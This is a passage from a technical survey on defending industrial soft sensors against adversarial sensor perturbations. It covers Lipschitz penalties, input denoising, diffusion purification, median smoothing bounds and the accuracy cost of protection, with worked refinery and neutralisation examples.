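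Weight decay is the most common smoothness penalty, although modellers usually add it to reduce overfitting. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values in each matrix. This keeps every singular value from becoming very large and so indirectly lowers the product of the layer norms, but it does so inefficiently. A matrix with 32 singular values of 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a penalty of 32, while a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 2 has twice the spectral norm and a penalty of 4. Spectral regularisation, which Luo and colleagues also review, avoids this mismatch by penalising only the largest singular value of each matrix.

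### Between the training points

A gradient penalty limits the slope at the training samples, but an attacker can move the readings away from those samples. For example, a model with one input might have two training samples, with output 0 at $x=0$ and output 1 at $x=1$. A straight line through them has slope 1 at both points. A curve that is flat near each sample and rises steeply from 0 to 1 halfway between them fits equally well and has slope 0 at both points. The penalty is therefore lower for the curve, even though the curve's Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large.

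Training rarely produces anything so extreme, because gradient descent tends to find fairly smooth functions and other samples usually lie nearby. But soft sensors have few samples, such as the 263 laboratory results at the Tüpras refinery. With that many samples and four independent Gaussian inputs, a sample's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.6 standard deviations away, six times the size of an attack that moves every input by 0.05. This distance shrinks when inputs are correlated and grows as inputs are added.

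Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the effect in image classifiers, where gradients were much smaller on the training set than on test data. They suggest that, away from the training samples, a network's gradients may return to roughly what they were before training. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still raise test accuracy slightly but severely damaged robustness. A modeller who uses only clean accuracy to decide when to stop training may therefore choose a network that is more sensitive to its inputs than necessary.

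A low average gradient norm can also hide a few very steep spots. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) presents a loss with separate penalties for the average gradient norm and for its maximum, which is the Lipschitz constant, but uses only the average for defence against attacks. This is the practical choice, since no one can find the maximum over a whole domain at every training step. Anil and colleagues say that penalties in general often work well and are easy to train with, but do not prove that any limit holds.

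Penalties can still be worth using. They constrain only the slope at each sample, whereas adversarial training uses inputs perturbed by up to the full budget, and *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* cites evidence that combining the two gives more robustness. One can also certify a penalised network after training by computing an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant with LipSDP or a similar method, provided that the bound is small enough to be useful.

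### When the process itself is steep

Neutralisation is a hard case for any limit on sensitivity. Suppose a plant treats waste water containing 0.01 mol/L of strong acid by adding strong base, and a soft sensor estimates the resulting pH from flow and concentration readings. With 99% of the exact dose, 0.0001 mol/L of acid remains and the pH is 4. With 101%, there is an equal excess of base and the pH is 10. A 2% change in the reagent therefore moves the pH by six units. (This ignores dilution and any buffering by other substances in the water.)

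A model with a small constant has to be wrong somewhere on this curve. Let the true value change by $D$ between two sets of readings a distance $w$ apart. The model's estimates at those points can differ by at most $Lw$. The remaining $D-Lw$ must appear as error at one end or the other, so at one of them

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac{D-Lw}{2}.$$

More data, a larger network or a better training method cannot lower this figure.

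Suppose the recorded doses run from 90% to 110% of the exact amount, which corresponds to a pH from 3 to 11, and we scale both ranges to 0–1. Between pH 4 and pH 10, $D$ is 0.75 and $w$ is 0.1. A model with the constant of 1.1 that worked well for the reactor has an error of at least $(0.75-0.11)/2=0.32$, or 2.6 pH units. The table repeats the calculation for other limits, each time using the pair of points around pH 7 that gives the largest unavoidable error.

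| Limit $L$ | Largest shift from altering the dose reading by 0.05 | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.44 pH units | 2.6 pH units |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.6 |

A sensitivity limit of 20 guarantees nothing, because it lets the estimate shift across the whole pH range. It also forces an error of 1.3 pH units near neutrality. The model needs a limit of about 540 to follow the curve exactly. The large errors fall around pH 7, where the plant is meant to operate.

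Other defences cannot avoid this conflict. A change of 0.05 in the scaled dose is 1% of the exact amount, and adding that much extra base to neutral water raises the pH from 7 to 10. An accurate soft sensor has to follow that change, so it also has to follow a falsified dose reading unless another reading contradicts it.

Real waste water often contains carbonates or weak acids, which make the curve much flatter. The soft sensor could also estimate the excess of acid or base instead of the pH. The excess varies almost linearly with the readings, so a constant close to 1 is enough, and a controller can act on the estimate directly. Estimating the excess removes the modelling error but not the physical sensitivity. A dose reading that is wrong by 1% can still lead the controller to discharge water at pH 10.

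A soft sensor may need a large Lipschitz constant even when the process is perfectly linear. In a distillation column, for example, the composition may depend on the difference between two neighbouring temperatures. If the temperatures have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14 in standardised units. To estimate a primary variable that depends entirely on this difference, a linear model needs coefficients of about +7.1 and −7.1, which give a constant of 10. With uncorrelated standardised inputs, a linear model never needs a constant above 1, because a larger one would make the estimate vary more than the primary variable does. Using the scaled temperature difference as an input would reduce the constant, but an attacker who altered one thermometer would still shift the estimate by the same amount.

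A modeller can also use the inequality to check a proposed limit before training. A model with constant $L$ can stay within an error of $\varepsilon$ on two plant samples only if their laboratory values differ by at most $L\|x_i-x_j\|+2\varepsilon$. The modeller can test every pair in the data, which for 263 results means 34,453 comparisons. If many pairs fail, the limit may be too tight, but laboratory error, a missing input or wrong sampling times can produce the same failures. These causes would be hard to tell apart at the Tüpras refinery, where nobody knew the exact time shift of the laboratory results.

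## Cleaning the inputs before the estimate is made

Input cleaning aims to separate changes caused by the process from those caused by an intruder, which a sensitivity limit treats alike. It adjusts the readings to look more like undisturbed plant data before the soft sensor uses them. The soft sensor does not have to change, so a plant can add this step to a model already in use. Each cleaning method assumes that disturbances differ from real process behaviour in a particular way, and removes only those that fit the assumption.

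### Filtering over time

A time filter relies on the process changing slowly and the disturbance changing quickly. The simplest is a moving average, which replaces each reading with the mean of the last $k$ readings and reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt k$. With one reading a minute and $k=15$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 falls to 0.013, and a false change of 0.05 in a single reading falls to 0.003. However, an intruder who controls a transmitter can sustain a false offset of 0.05, which passes through in full once it has lasted 15 minutes.

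A median filter returns the middle value of the last 15 readings. Up to seven altered readings, however extreme, cannot move it outside the range of the unaltered ones, but eight can move it anywhere.

Both filters distort real changes as well. Suppose the temperature in a column rises by 3 K and stays there.

| Readings since the rise | Moving average shows | Median shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 K | 0 K |
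| 5 | 1.0 K | 0 K |
| 8 | 1.6 K | 3.0 K |
| 15 | 3.0 K | 3.0 K |

If the temperature returns to normal after five minutes, the average peaks at 1 K and the median never shows the rise, so a short burst of off-specification product could pass unnoticed. When a temperature climbs steadily, the moving average lags seven minutes behind it, and a controller that uses the filtered value responds to an outdated temperature. Engineers would usually have to make such a controller slower to keep it stable.

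### Rounding to a grid

Quantisation rounds each reading to the nearest point on a fixed grid. This removes a small alteration completely if the undisturbed reading lies well away from the boundaries where rounding switches from one grid point to the next.

The assumption fails for readings spread evenly over their range. With a grid step of 0.1 and an alteration of 0.05, half the readings are far enough from a boundary to round to the same value as before, and the other half jump by a full 0.1, so the average shift is still 0.05. In the earlier model with 16 inputs and weights of ±0.5, the worst alteration moves the estimate by 0.4 without rounding. With rounding, the shift is still 0.4 on average, but it reaches 0.8 if every reading lies near a boundary. Rounding also adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06 to the estimates from unaltered readings. For the de-ethanizer temperature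 in the LPG data, a step of 0.1 of the range is 2.8 K, so rounding can also remove real changes of 1 or 2 K.

The method came from image classification, where the assumption sometimes holds. *QuSecNets* (2018) found that rounding worked better on handwritten digits than on colour photographs, and attributed this to the clustered distribution of the digit data. Readings from a valve that is either open or shut are clustered, but most temperature and flow readings are not. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) instead describes each patch of an image as a combination of learned patterns, keeps only the largest coefficients, and rounds those with a threshold tied to the perturbation budget.

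Gradient masking makes tests of quantisation easy to misread. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack stops at once.

### Training and using a denoising autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder learns what normal combinations of readings look like and adjusts unusual combinations towards them. It therefore relies on disturbances breaking the usual relations between readings. *Autoencoder-Based Dempster-Shafer Decision-Making Framework for Intelligent Process Monitoring* describes how to train one on chemical process data.

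1. Take a sample $x$ of normal readings and corrupt it to get $\tilde x$, for example by adding Gaussian noise or setting some readings to zero.
2. An encoder turns $\tilde x$ into internal features, $h=a(W_E\tilde x+b_E)$, where $a$ is an activation function. There are usually fewer features than readings.
3. A decoder turns the features back into a full set of readings, $\hat x=a(W_D h+b_D)$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, the distance from the *original* sample.

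Since the target in step 4 is the sample before corruption, copying the input is not a good solution. In use, the live readings go through the network once, without added artificial noise, and the soft sensor receives $\hat x$.

None of these steps requires laboratory values. This is a considerable advantage over adversarial training for a plant like the Tüpras refinery, which has few laboratory results but many readings.

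The artificial corruption may not resemble what happens in the plant. Li and Zhao (2024) give this as a reason why ordinary denoising autoencoders perform poorly on real chemical process data. In *Adaptive denoising autoencoder for robust fault detection*, they replace the hand-chosen noise with a chain of autoencoders modelled on diffusion. Even the "clean" samples contain measurement noise. *Contrastive blind denoising autoencoder for real time denoising* (2023) presents a denoising autoencoder that needs no prior knowledge of the noise.

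### Which alterations a denoiser removes

*Industrial Control under Non-Ideal Measurements* describes the denoising autoencoder as a non-linear extension of principal component analysis (PCA), which splits the readings into a signal space and a noise space and keeps only the signal. The linear case is easy to work through with the two thermocouples from earlier, which measure the same tray temperature and have a correlation of 0.99.

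Plot one reading against the other, in standard-deviation units. Normal data form a narrow band along the diagonal. The variance along the band is 1.99 and the variance across it is only 0.01. If the training noise has variance $s^2$, the best linear denoiser multiplies any movement in a direction with variance $v$ by

$$\frac{v}{v+s^2}.$$

With $s=0.3$, the denoiser keeps 96% of a movement along the band and 10% of a movement across it. The table shows the effect on an estimate with coefficients 1.8 and −1.0.

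| Alteration of the two readings | After cleaning | Shift without cleaning | Shift with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and −0.05 | +0.005 and −0.005 | 0.140 | 0.014 |
| +0.05 and +0.05 | +0.048 and +0.048 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The denoiser removes most of any alteration that moves the tray's temperature readings apart, because the altered readings don't fit the relationship it has learned between them. It can't distinguish an alteration that moves them together from a real rise in the tray's temperature, so it has no basis for removing it.

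With more readings, mass and energy balances keep normal data close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are instruments. Denoising removes most of an alteration that leads away from the surface but keeps one that runs along it. Suppose 33 readings can vary in only five independent ways. A denoiser that projects onto those five directions reduces independent random noise to about 39% of its size, but it does not reduce an attacker's alteration that lies entirely within them. Testing the denoiser with random noise would therefore overstate its protection against attacks.

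The attacker can find such directions because the denoiser and soft sensor together form one function, $g(x)=f(D(x))$, with its own gradient. In the thermocouple example, $g$ is another linear model, with coefficients of about 0.52 and 0.24. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives the same coefficients when its penalty is 0.09, the variance of the training noise. The main benefit of a separate denoiser for a linear soft sensor is therefore that it can learn the correlations from readings that have no laboratory values.

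A non-linear denoiser can make the combined function steeper. Suppose a plant makes two grades of product, and one scaled reading is −1 for the first grade and +1 for the second. The best denoiser for noise of 0.3 returns $\tanh(x/0.09)$, which pushes every reading towards the nearer grade. Its slope is 11 halfway between the grades, so an alteration of 0.05 there becomes 0.50 after cleaning. Readings near the midpoint are rare in steady operation but occur during a change of grade. According to *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), which concerns images, attacks designed around an autoencoder defence can defeat it.

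### When one sensor is badly wrong

A denoiser of this kind also works poorly when one instrument has a large fault. If one thermocouple reads three standard deviations too high, the same linear denoiser leaves an error of about 1.6 in that reading and introduces an error of about 1.3 in the healthy one, because half of the fault looks like a real temperature rise. With both coefficients at 0.4, denoising reduces the shift in the estimate only from 1.20 to 1.15.

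Identifying the faulty reading and reconstructing it from the others works better. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) trains a transformer to predict masked sensor values. On HAI, a public dataset from an industrial control testbed, it detected small constant offsets much better than the same transformer trained by ordinary regression. *Research on anomaly data preprocessing technology* puts such a system in front of a soft sensor. One network locates the abnormal readings, and a masked autoencoder then replaces them. On Tennessee Eastman data, the reconstructed readings differed from the true ones by 0.0636% on average, with an $R^2$ of 0.9761. An error that small may still matter if the soft sensor depends on a small difference between two readings.

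Both methods can identify an altered instrument only if enough of the others are unaltered, so they cannot detect an attack that changes all the readings consistently.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for noise and faults

Broken sensors and noisy signals are much more common in plants than intruders, but few plants have labelled examples of every fault that might occur. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) proposed treating adversarial examples as one kind of input fault. Soft sensor researchers have applied this idea in reverse, training models on adversarial examples in the hope that the models will tolerate ordinary faults.

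*Adversarial training-based denoising autoencoder for robustness against industrial data noise* changes step 1 of the training procedure by using a gradient attack to produce the corruption. The method (Adv-DAE) therefore needs only noise-free data and no assumed noise distribution. In tests on image benchmarks, the Tennessee Eastman process and a real aluminium electrolysis process, it extracted more robust features than the methods it was compared with. However, the corruption that most harms the reconstruction can differ from the one that most harms the soft sensor's estimate. In the thermocouple example, the alteration that moves both readings together is the hardest to undo, and a denoiser that learns to resist it also learns to suppress real temperature changes.

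The deep supervised variational autoencoder (Adv-DSVAE) presented by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training-Based Deep Layer-Wise Probabilistic Network for Enhancing Soft Sensor Modeling*, is meant for industrial data with heavy noise and missing values. A variational autoencoder encodes each sample as a small cloud: the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every feature, and the decoder works from a random draw. A penalty of

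$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1\right)$$

per feature keeps the clouds from shrinking to points, since it grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The decoder therefore has to give nearly the same answer throughout each cloud. "Supervised" means that the features also have to predict the primary variable.

*Dynamic Variational Autoencoder Regressor for Soft Sensor Modeling* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination, but without adversarial training, to estimate the melt index of polypropylene, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. The loss combines a reconstruction term, the penalty above and a regression term, and the model outputs a confidence interval with each estimate. The interval reflects the scatter in the training data and does not limit how far an altered reading can move the estimate. An attack may shift the whole interval without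 widening it.

*A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* proposes a fault-tolerant model, a two-stage recurrent network that accounts for uncertainty. "Zero-shot" here means training on only fault-free data, with adversarial examples in place of faulty inputs. On the Tennessee Eastman process and a real multiphase flow process, the model's accuracy did not fall significantly when sensors were faulty.

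All three adversarially trained models were tested for tolerance of noise, missing data or faults, and their results provide no evidence that they would resist an attacker. The same is true of *Fault-Tolerant Soft Sensor Modeling* (2025), which gives more weight in training to the groups of samples on which the model does badly. Its model had the best average accuracy under new fault conditions on data from Tennessee Eastman and a three-phase flow facility.

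*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether adversarial examples make good stand-ins for faults. Its models forecast future values, but two of the four tasks resemble soft sensing, since they predict air pollution from 12 input channels and wind turbine power from 65. The eight faults include offsets of up to 0.75 standard deviations, single spikes of up to 7.5, frozen sensors, and gaps of up to half the input window. Adversarial training and training on random noise reduced the degradation most where faults in the measured values caused most of it. On road traffic data, where missing readings caused most of the degradation, training on simulated faults of related kinds worked best. Training on alterations of limited size evidently prepares a model better for wrong values than for missing ones, and it isn't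 clear that using the gradient to choose those alterations gains much over adding random noise. Windmann and colleagues deliberately left adversarial attacks out of the scored faults.

Noise tolerance was a poor guide to attack resistance in the one study that measured both on a deployed type of virtual sensor. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) estimated the fuel injected into an engine from a time series of one sensor and a single reading of another. The network had one hidden layer of 32 units, and the training set had 20,000 samples. Perturbations were limited to 1% of the range for each value in the time series and 0.1% for the other sensor. The table gives the mean relative error.

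| Training | Unaltered | Random noise | Gradient attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Against a computed bound | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Training with random noise worked as intended against random noise. Under attack, the same model's error was still more than four times as large.

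The last row comes from a method that computes upper and lower limits on the output for all perturbations within the budget and trains on the worse of the two. Because the network is small, Wong and colleagues could also compute the exact worst case by integer programming, which took 15 to 20 minutes for the 1,000 test samples. The gradient attack came within two percentage points of that result in every row, so it estimated the worst case well here.

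### Diffusion models

Most recent work on cleaning sensor data uses diffusion models, which extend the denoising autoencoder to many noise levels. The network learns to recover clean data from copies with added Gaussian noise of random strength. When the training loss is squared error, the best possible output is the average of the clean states that could have produced the noisy input.

To use such a model as a defence, the operator first adds noise to the received readings and then uses the model to remove it in steps. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) applies this to network traffic and notes that the protected model needs no retraining. The added noise is meant to mask the alteration. If the noise's standard deviation is twice the $\ell_2$ size of the alteration, the distributions of the noisy original and noisy altered readings overlap by about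 80%, and the model usually cannot distinguish between them.

A model with more inputs needs more noise to mask a perturbation of the same size on each reading. For the debutanizer model, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.35 (0.05 on each reading) requires noise of 0.7 standard deviations on every reading. That much noise also hides much of the information about the current state of the process, and the diffusion model replaces it with typical values.

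For this reason, researchers who clean sensor signals for other purposes tend to avoid or limit the added noise. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds no noise when in use, because noise destroys features of the signal. *Diffusion Denoiser-Aided Gyrocompassing* (2025) keeps the noise level low to preserve the faint signal of the Earth's rotation in a low-cost gyroscope. *Denoising Data with Measurement Error Using a Reproducing Kernel-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) starts the removal process directly from the contaminated data. These choices preserve the signal, but they also leave too little added noise to mask an adversarial alteration, so the defence depends on the same geometry as an ordinary denoising autoencoder.

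Two papers come closer to industrial estimation. *Variance-Corrected Wavelet Diffusion for Industrial Sensor Signal Augmentation and Denoising* (2026) generates and cleans industrial sensor signals, with tests on two public datasets. *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout* (2026) estimates the electric current at 4,089 points inside a South Korean fusion device from 20 quantities that remain available when some sensors have failed. Both deal with scarce data, noise or lost sensors, and neither is a defence against attack. For attacks on industrial data, *INTARG* (2026) cites diffusion-based cleaning for a model that classifies power-system events under real-time constraints.

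Computing time could be a constraint. The gyroscope denoiser has 452,530 parameters, about 75 times as many as the silicon soft sensor described earlier, and a diffusion model may have to run many times to clean each sample.

### Median smoothing and its guarantee

Averaging the model's estimates over noisy copies of the readings can also give a guarantee, without a denoiser. The assumption is that a harmful alteration exploits a narrow irregularity in the model, which averaging over nearby readings smooths out. The guarantee holds for any model, but the guaranteed interval is wide if this assumption fails.

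Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed the regression version for systems that predict the corner coordinates of objects in images. The software makes many copies of the readings, adds independent Gaussian noise $G$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the soft sensor on all of them and returns the median output:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{median} f(x+G).$$

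For any alteration with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\delta$, the smoothed estimate stays between the $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$ percentiles of the noisy outputs at $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

If $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the budget is half the noise standard deviation. Since $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose a C5 soft sensor's noisy outputs have a 31st percentile of 1.62%, a median of 1.70% and a 69th percentile of 1.79%. The smoothed estimate is then 1.70%, and no alteration within the budget can move it below 1.62% or above 1.79%.

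Altering the readings shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of these copies, 31% have outputs above 1.79%. A shift of half a standard deviation can raise that share to 50% at most, which happens if those copies all lie on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The median output can therefore reach 1.79% but go no higher.

The limits also apply when someone has already altered the received readings. The smoothed estimate from the *unaltered* readings then lies within the same interval, provided the alteration was within the budget. An operator could therefore see the interval next to the live estimate. In this example the whole interval is below the 2% limit, so no alteration within the budget could have brought the smoothed estimate down from above that limit. The true C5 content may still exceed 2%, because the interval does not include the clean error.

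Using the mean instead of the median gives a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme outputs can move the mean a long way. The bound then depends on the full range of outputs the model could produce. If that range is 0% to 5% C5 and the mean is 2%, the same noise and budget guarantee only that the estimate stays between 1.1% and 3.0%, even if the model's output barely changes near these readings.

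### Are the bounds narrow enough for a plant?

Median smoothing gives a linear soft sensor no additional protection, because it leaves the estimate unchanged. The limits it provides are exactly $\pm\delta\|\beta\|_2$, the worst case that already follows from the coefficients. In a neural network, smoothing can remove narrow spikes in the response, and the limits are informative because they are not apparent from the weights.

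The software has to estimate the percentiles from a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies, so each prediction took 2,000 times as much computation. They also required 99.999% confidence in each limit. In the C5 example, this would mean using roughly the 74th percentile instead of the 69th, which makes the interval about a quarter wider if the outputs are Gaussian. With only 200 copies, the interval would be nearly twice its original width.

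The extra computation matters less for soft sensors than for image models. Processing 2,000 copies with a 6,000-parameter network takes about 12 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a small fraction of a second, and many plants need an estimate only once a minute. The computation is harder to fit on an engine controller, where Wong and colleagues had to keep their network very small just to run it once.

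The number of inputs is a harder problem. With noise of 0.1, the debutanizer model's budget of 0.35 is 3.5 standard deviations, so the limits become the 0.02nd and 99.98th percentiles. At the same confidence, the software would need about 50,000 copies to state any upper limit. Noise of 0.7 would bring back the 31st and 69th percentiles, but the soft sensor would then receive readings unlike any it was fitted to.

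Putting a denoiser in front of the soft sensor helps with smoothing, and the guarantee covers both because smoothing treats them as one function. When Chiang and colleagues removed the denoiser from their best configuration, the detector's average precision fell from 32.0% to 9.5% and the guaranteed precision fell from 4.2% to 0.4%. The guaranteed figure was very low even with the denoiser, but an actual attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, so they conclude that the limits are probably quite loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies.

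On a steep process the interval is wide for a different reason, which is that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. In the neutralisation example, the pH always rises with the dose, so the median estimate over noisy copies of the dose reading is the same as the estimate from the original reading. Smoothing therefore leaves the estimate accurate. At neutrality, the guaranteed interval for a 1% alteration of the dose runs from pH 4 to pH 10. A better computation could not narrow this interval, because a dose error of that size really can move the pH that far.

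## What protection costs on clean plant data

A soft sensor gives the same estimate for a real temperature change and a forged one if all its inputs have the same values in both cases. Suppose a real rise of half a kelvin in a distillation column adds 0.1 percentage points of impurity to the product, while a forged rise adds none. The absolute errors in the two cases must then add up to at least 0.1 percentage points. Protecting the model against the forged reading therefore makes it less accurate when the rise is real.

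The argument is valid, but its premises often fail in a plant. How much accuracy a protected soft sensor loses on clean data depends mostly on which premises hold.

### Where the argument fails

Another reading may help distinguish a real change from a forged one. If three thermometers are in the same place, a real temperature rise moves all three and therefore their median, while forging one signal has little effect on the median. The median of three readings has about 16% more random error than their mean, but a third less than a single thermometer.

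Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, extend this idea to instruments that measure different things. Before training, a language model uses the plant's documents to describe what each variable measures. A small numerical model then uses those descriptions to predict each reading from the others. If one reading conflicts with its prediction much more than the others do with theirs, the method moves it towards the prediction. Zong and colleagues tested the method with eight network designs on ladle preheating in a steel plant, a mine-waste thickener and a simulated penicillin fermentation. On test data without artificial corruption, the MAE fell by 30.7% on average.

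Twelve of the 15 penicillin test batches contain faults or run under a different control system, so that figure only partly reflects how the method affects accuracy on clean readings. It does show that a correction based on other instruments need not raise the error. When 22 readings shifted together, the method did not correct the vessel volume. That is right for a real change in operation, but it would also let a coordinated attack through, and the tests did not include any attacks.

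The argument also fails for an input that carries no information about the primary variable. Take a linear model with 49 independent inputs, of which only one matters, with a slope of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the plant has 263 laboratory results, least squares gives each useless input a coefficient of about 0.02 in size by chance. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 can then shift the estimate by 0.09, compared with 0.05 through the useful input alone. Dropping the 48 useless inputs improves both protection and accuracy, because it removes the extra shift and lowers the clean squared error from 0.111 to 0.090.

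Scarce or noisy data have a similar effect, because the unprotected model then fits some of the noise. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) works out the effect for independent Gaussian inputs and $\ell_2$ attacks. With fewer samples than coefficients, adversarial training at small and moderate budgets lowered the clean error. At ten samples per coefficient, the benefit had almost disappeared, and larger budgets raised the error. Noise made up half the output variance in the paper's plots, so a plant with more precise laboratory analyses would probably lose the benefit sooner.

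The plant may not need protection from the most harmful change. For linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that a model with many inputs can tolerate all but a chosen small share of random changes with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data, because such changes mostly cancel out. The loss from worst-case protection does not vanish in this way.

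### One input, worked through

The simplest case in which every premise holds has one standardised input, a true slope of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 and unlimited data. A model with slope $b$ has a clean squared error of $C=(1-b)^2+0.09$. For Gaussian data, the formula of Javanmard and colleagues gives the worst-case squared error at budget $\delta$ as

$$C+\delta^2b^2+1.60\,\delta\,b\sqrt{C}.$$

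Adversarial training chooses the slope that minimises this expression.

| Budget | Fitted slope | Clean squared error | Worst case at slope 1 | Worst case at fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.0907 (+0.8%) | 0.148 | 0.147 (−0.6%) |
| 0.3 | 0.907 | 0.0986 (+9.5%) | 0.324 | 0.309 (−4.5%) |
| 0.6 | 0.767 | 0.144 (+60%) | 0.737 | 0.635 (−14%) |

At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly, but it also gives little protection. Even at 0.3, it removes less than 5% of the worst-case squared error. The model has only one source of information, so training can protect it only by making it rely less on that source, which works poorly at any budget.

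More data or computing power would not remove the trade-off between clean error and worst-case error. Javanmard and colleagues derived the lowest worst-case error that any linear model can reach at each level of clean error. With independent inputs, the best models use the true coefficients multiplied by a common factor of at most 1. Adversarial training approaches the lowest worst-case error as the number of samples per coefficient grows.

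### Why the same budget can cost 0.2% or 35%

Plant readings are usually correlated, and correlation can greatly increase the error that protection adds on clean data. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, analyse linear models with correlated Gaussian inputs and any attack norm. They show that a model fitted with a penalty of $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error. A plant gets near-best protection if it can accept the clean error that this penalty adds, but it may have to give up some protection if it needs more accurate estimates.

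For an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 and a single standardised input, the penalty shrinks the slope by 0.25%, so the threshold is an error of 0.25% of the primary variable's predictable spread. If the primary variable instead depends on the difference between two temperatures whose correlation with each other is 0.99, the coefficients have to be about +7.1 and −7.1, as in the earlier distillation example. The same penalty then shrinks them by 20%.

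With noise of 0.3 as before, adversarial training at this budget raises the clean squared error by 0.2% for the single input and by 35% for the temperature difference. The temperature-difference model's large coefficients turn an alteration of 0.05 into a shift of 0.5 in the estimate, so it is as exposed as the single-input model would be at a budget of 0.5. For the same reason, protecting a soft sensor on a steep process such as pH neutralisation adds a lot of clean error. The budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost, and a developer should first check how far the estimate moves within it.

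### Costs that better training can remove

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean data more than is theoretically necessary. One reason is robust overfitting, in which the model fits its training attack at the expense of other data. On the silicon data, ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the clean error, while domain-adaptive training with the same attack brought it slightly below its original level, so almost none of the increase was necessary for the protection achieved. In the rotor study, the loss of accuracy was much smaller, and feature anchoring removed most of it.

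Excessive regularisation is a different fault, in which the model is less sensitive than it needs to be because the training budget exceeds the real threat, the penalty is too strong or the network is too simple. Its error is then high even on the training samples, altered or not. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Nakkiran that the accuracy loss in classifiers comes from model classes that are not complex enough. A paper by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, cited in *Robust Alignment* (2026), concerns "excessive margin", meaning that a classifier's decision boundaries are further from the data than necessary.

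A developer can distinguish excessive regularisation from a true trade-off by gradually reducing the penalty or the perturbation budget used in training. If a reduction lowers the clean error without raising the worst-case error at the perturbation size that matters for the plant, the stronger setting was reducing accuracy without adding protection. This test needs a strong attack or a computed bound, because a weak attack would miss a rise in worst-case error.

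The comparison can also understate the accuracy lost to protection if the unprotected model is worse than it should be. Tan and Wu's large reactor networks, for example, became far more accurate under a sensitivity limit because they had been fitting noise. Peng and Yang (2026) show in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that fitting noisy training values exactly also makes a model more vulnerable than it needs to be. An attacker can move the readings to a nearby training sample whose laboratory value was badly wrong, and the model will reproduce that error.

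More data make this vulnerability worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If the laboratory noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and one training sample lies within the attacker's reach, that sample's error is typically about 0.2. With ten samples in reach, the largest error is typically 0.55, and with a hundred it is 0.81. The error on unaltered data may not reveal this, since some models that fit every sample exactly still reach the best possible rate of convergence on such data. Stopping training earlier or adding a moderate penalty can reduce the vulnerability with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered data. The remaining error term depends on the size of the attack and the smoothness of the true function, and no amount of data removes it.

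Two other ways to reduce the accuracy lost on clean data are worth testing on soft sensors. The first is to train on the many plant readings that lack laboratory values. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work in which one model labels such unlabelled data and a second model trains on them, which improved robustness. The second is to use the protected model only for suspicious samples. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) does this for models that estimate the remaining life of aircraft engines, using a detector to send suspicious samples to an adversarially retrained model and the rest to the ordinary one.

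If retraining raises the clean error by 10% and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean samples, the average increase falls to 0.5%. But every attack the detector misses reaches the unprotected model. The better detector of Gungor and colleagues averaged 89% on a measure that weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. That score alone does not give the false-alarm rate, which determines how much the average clean error rises.

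### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

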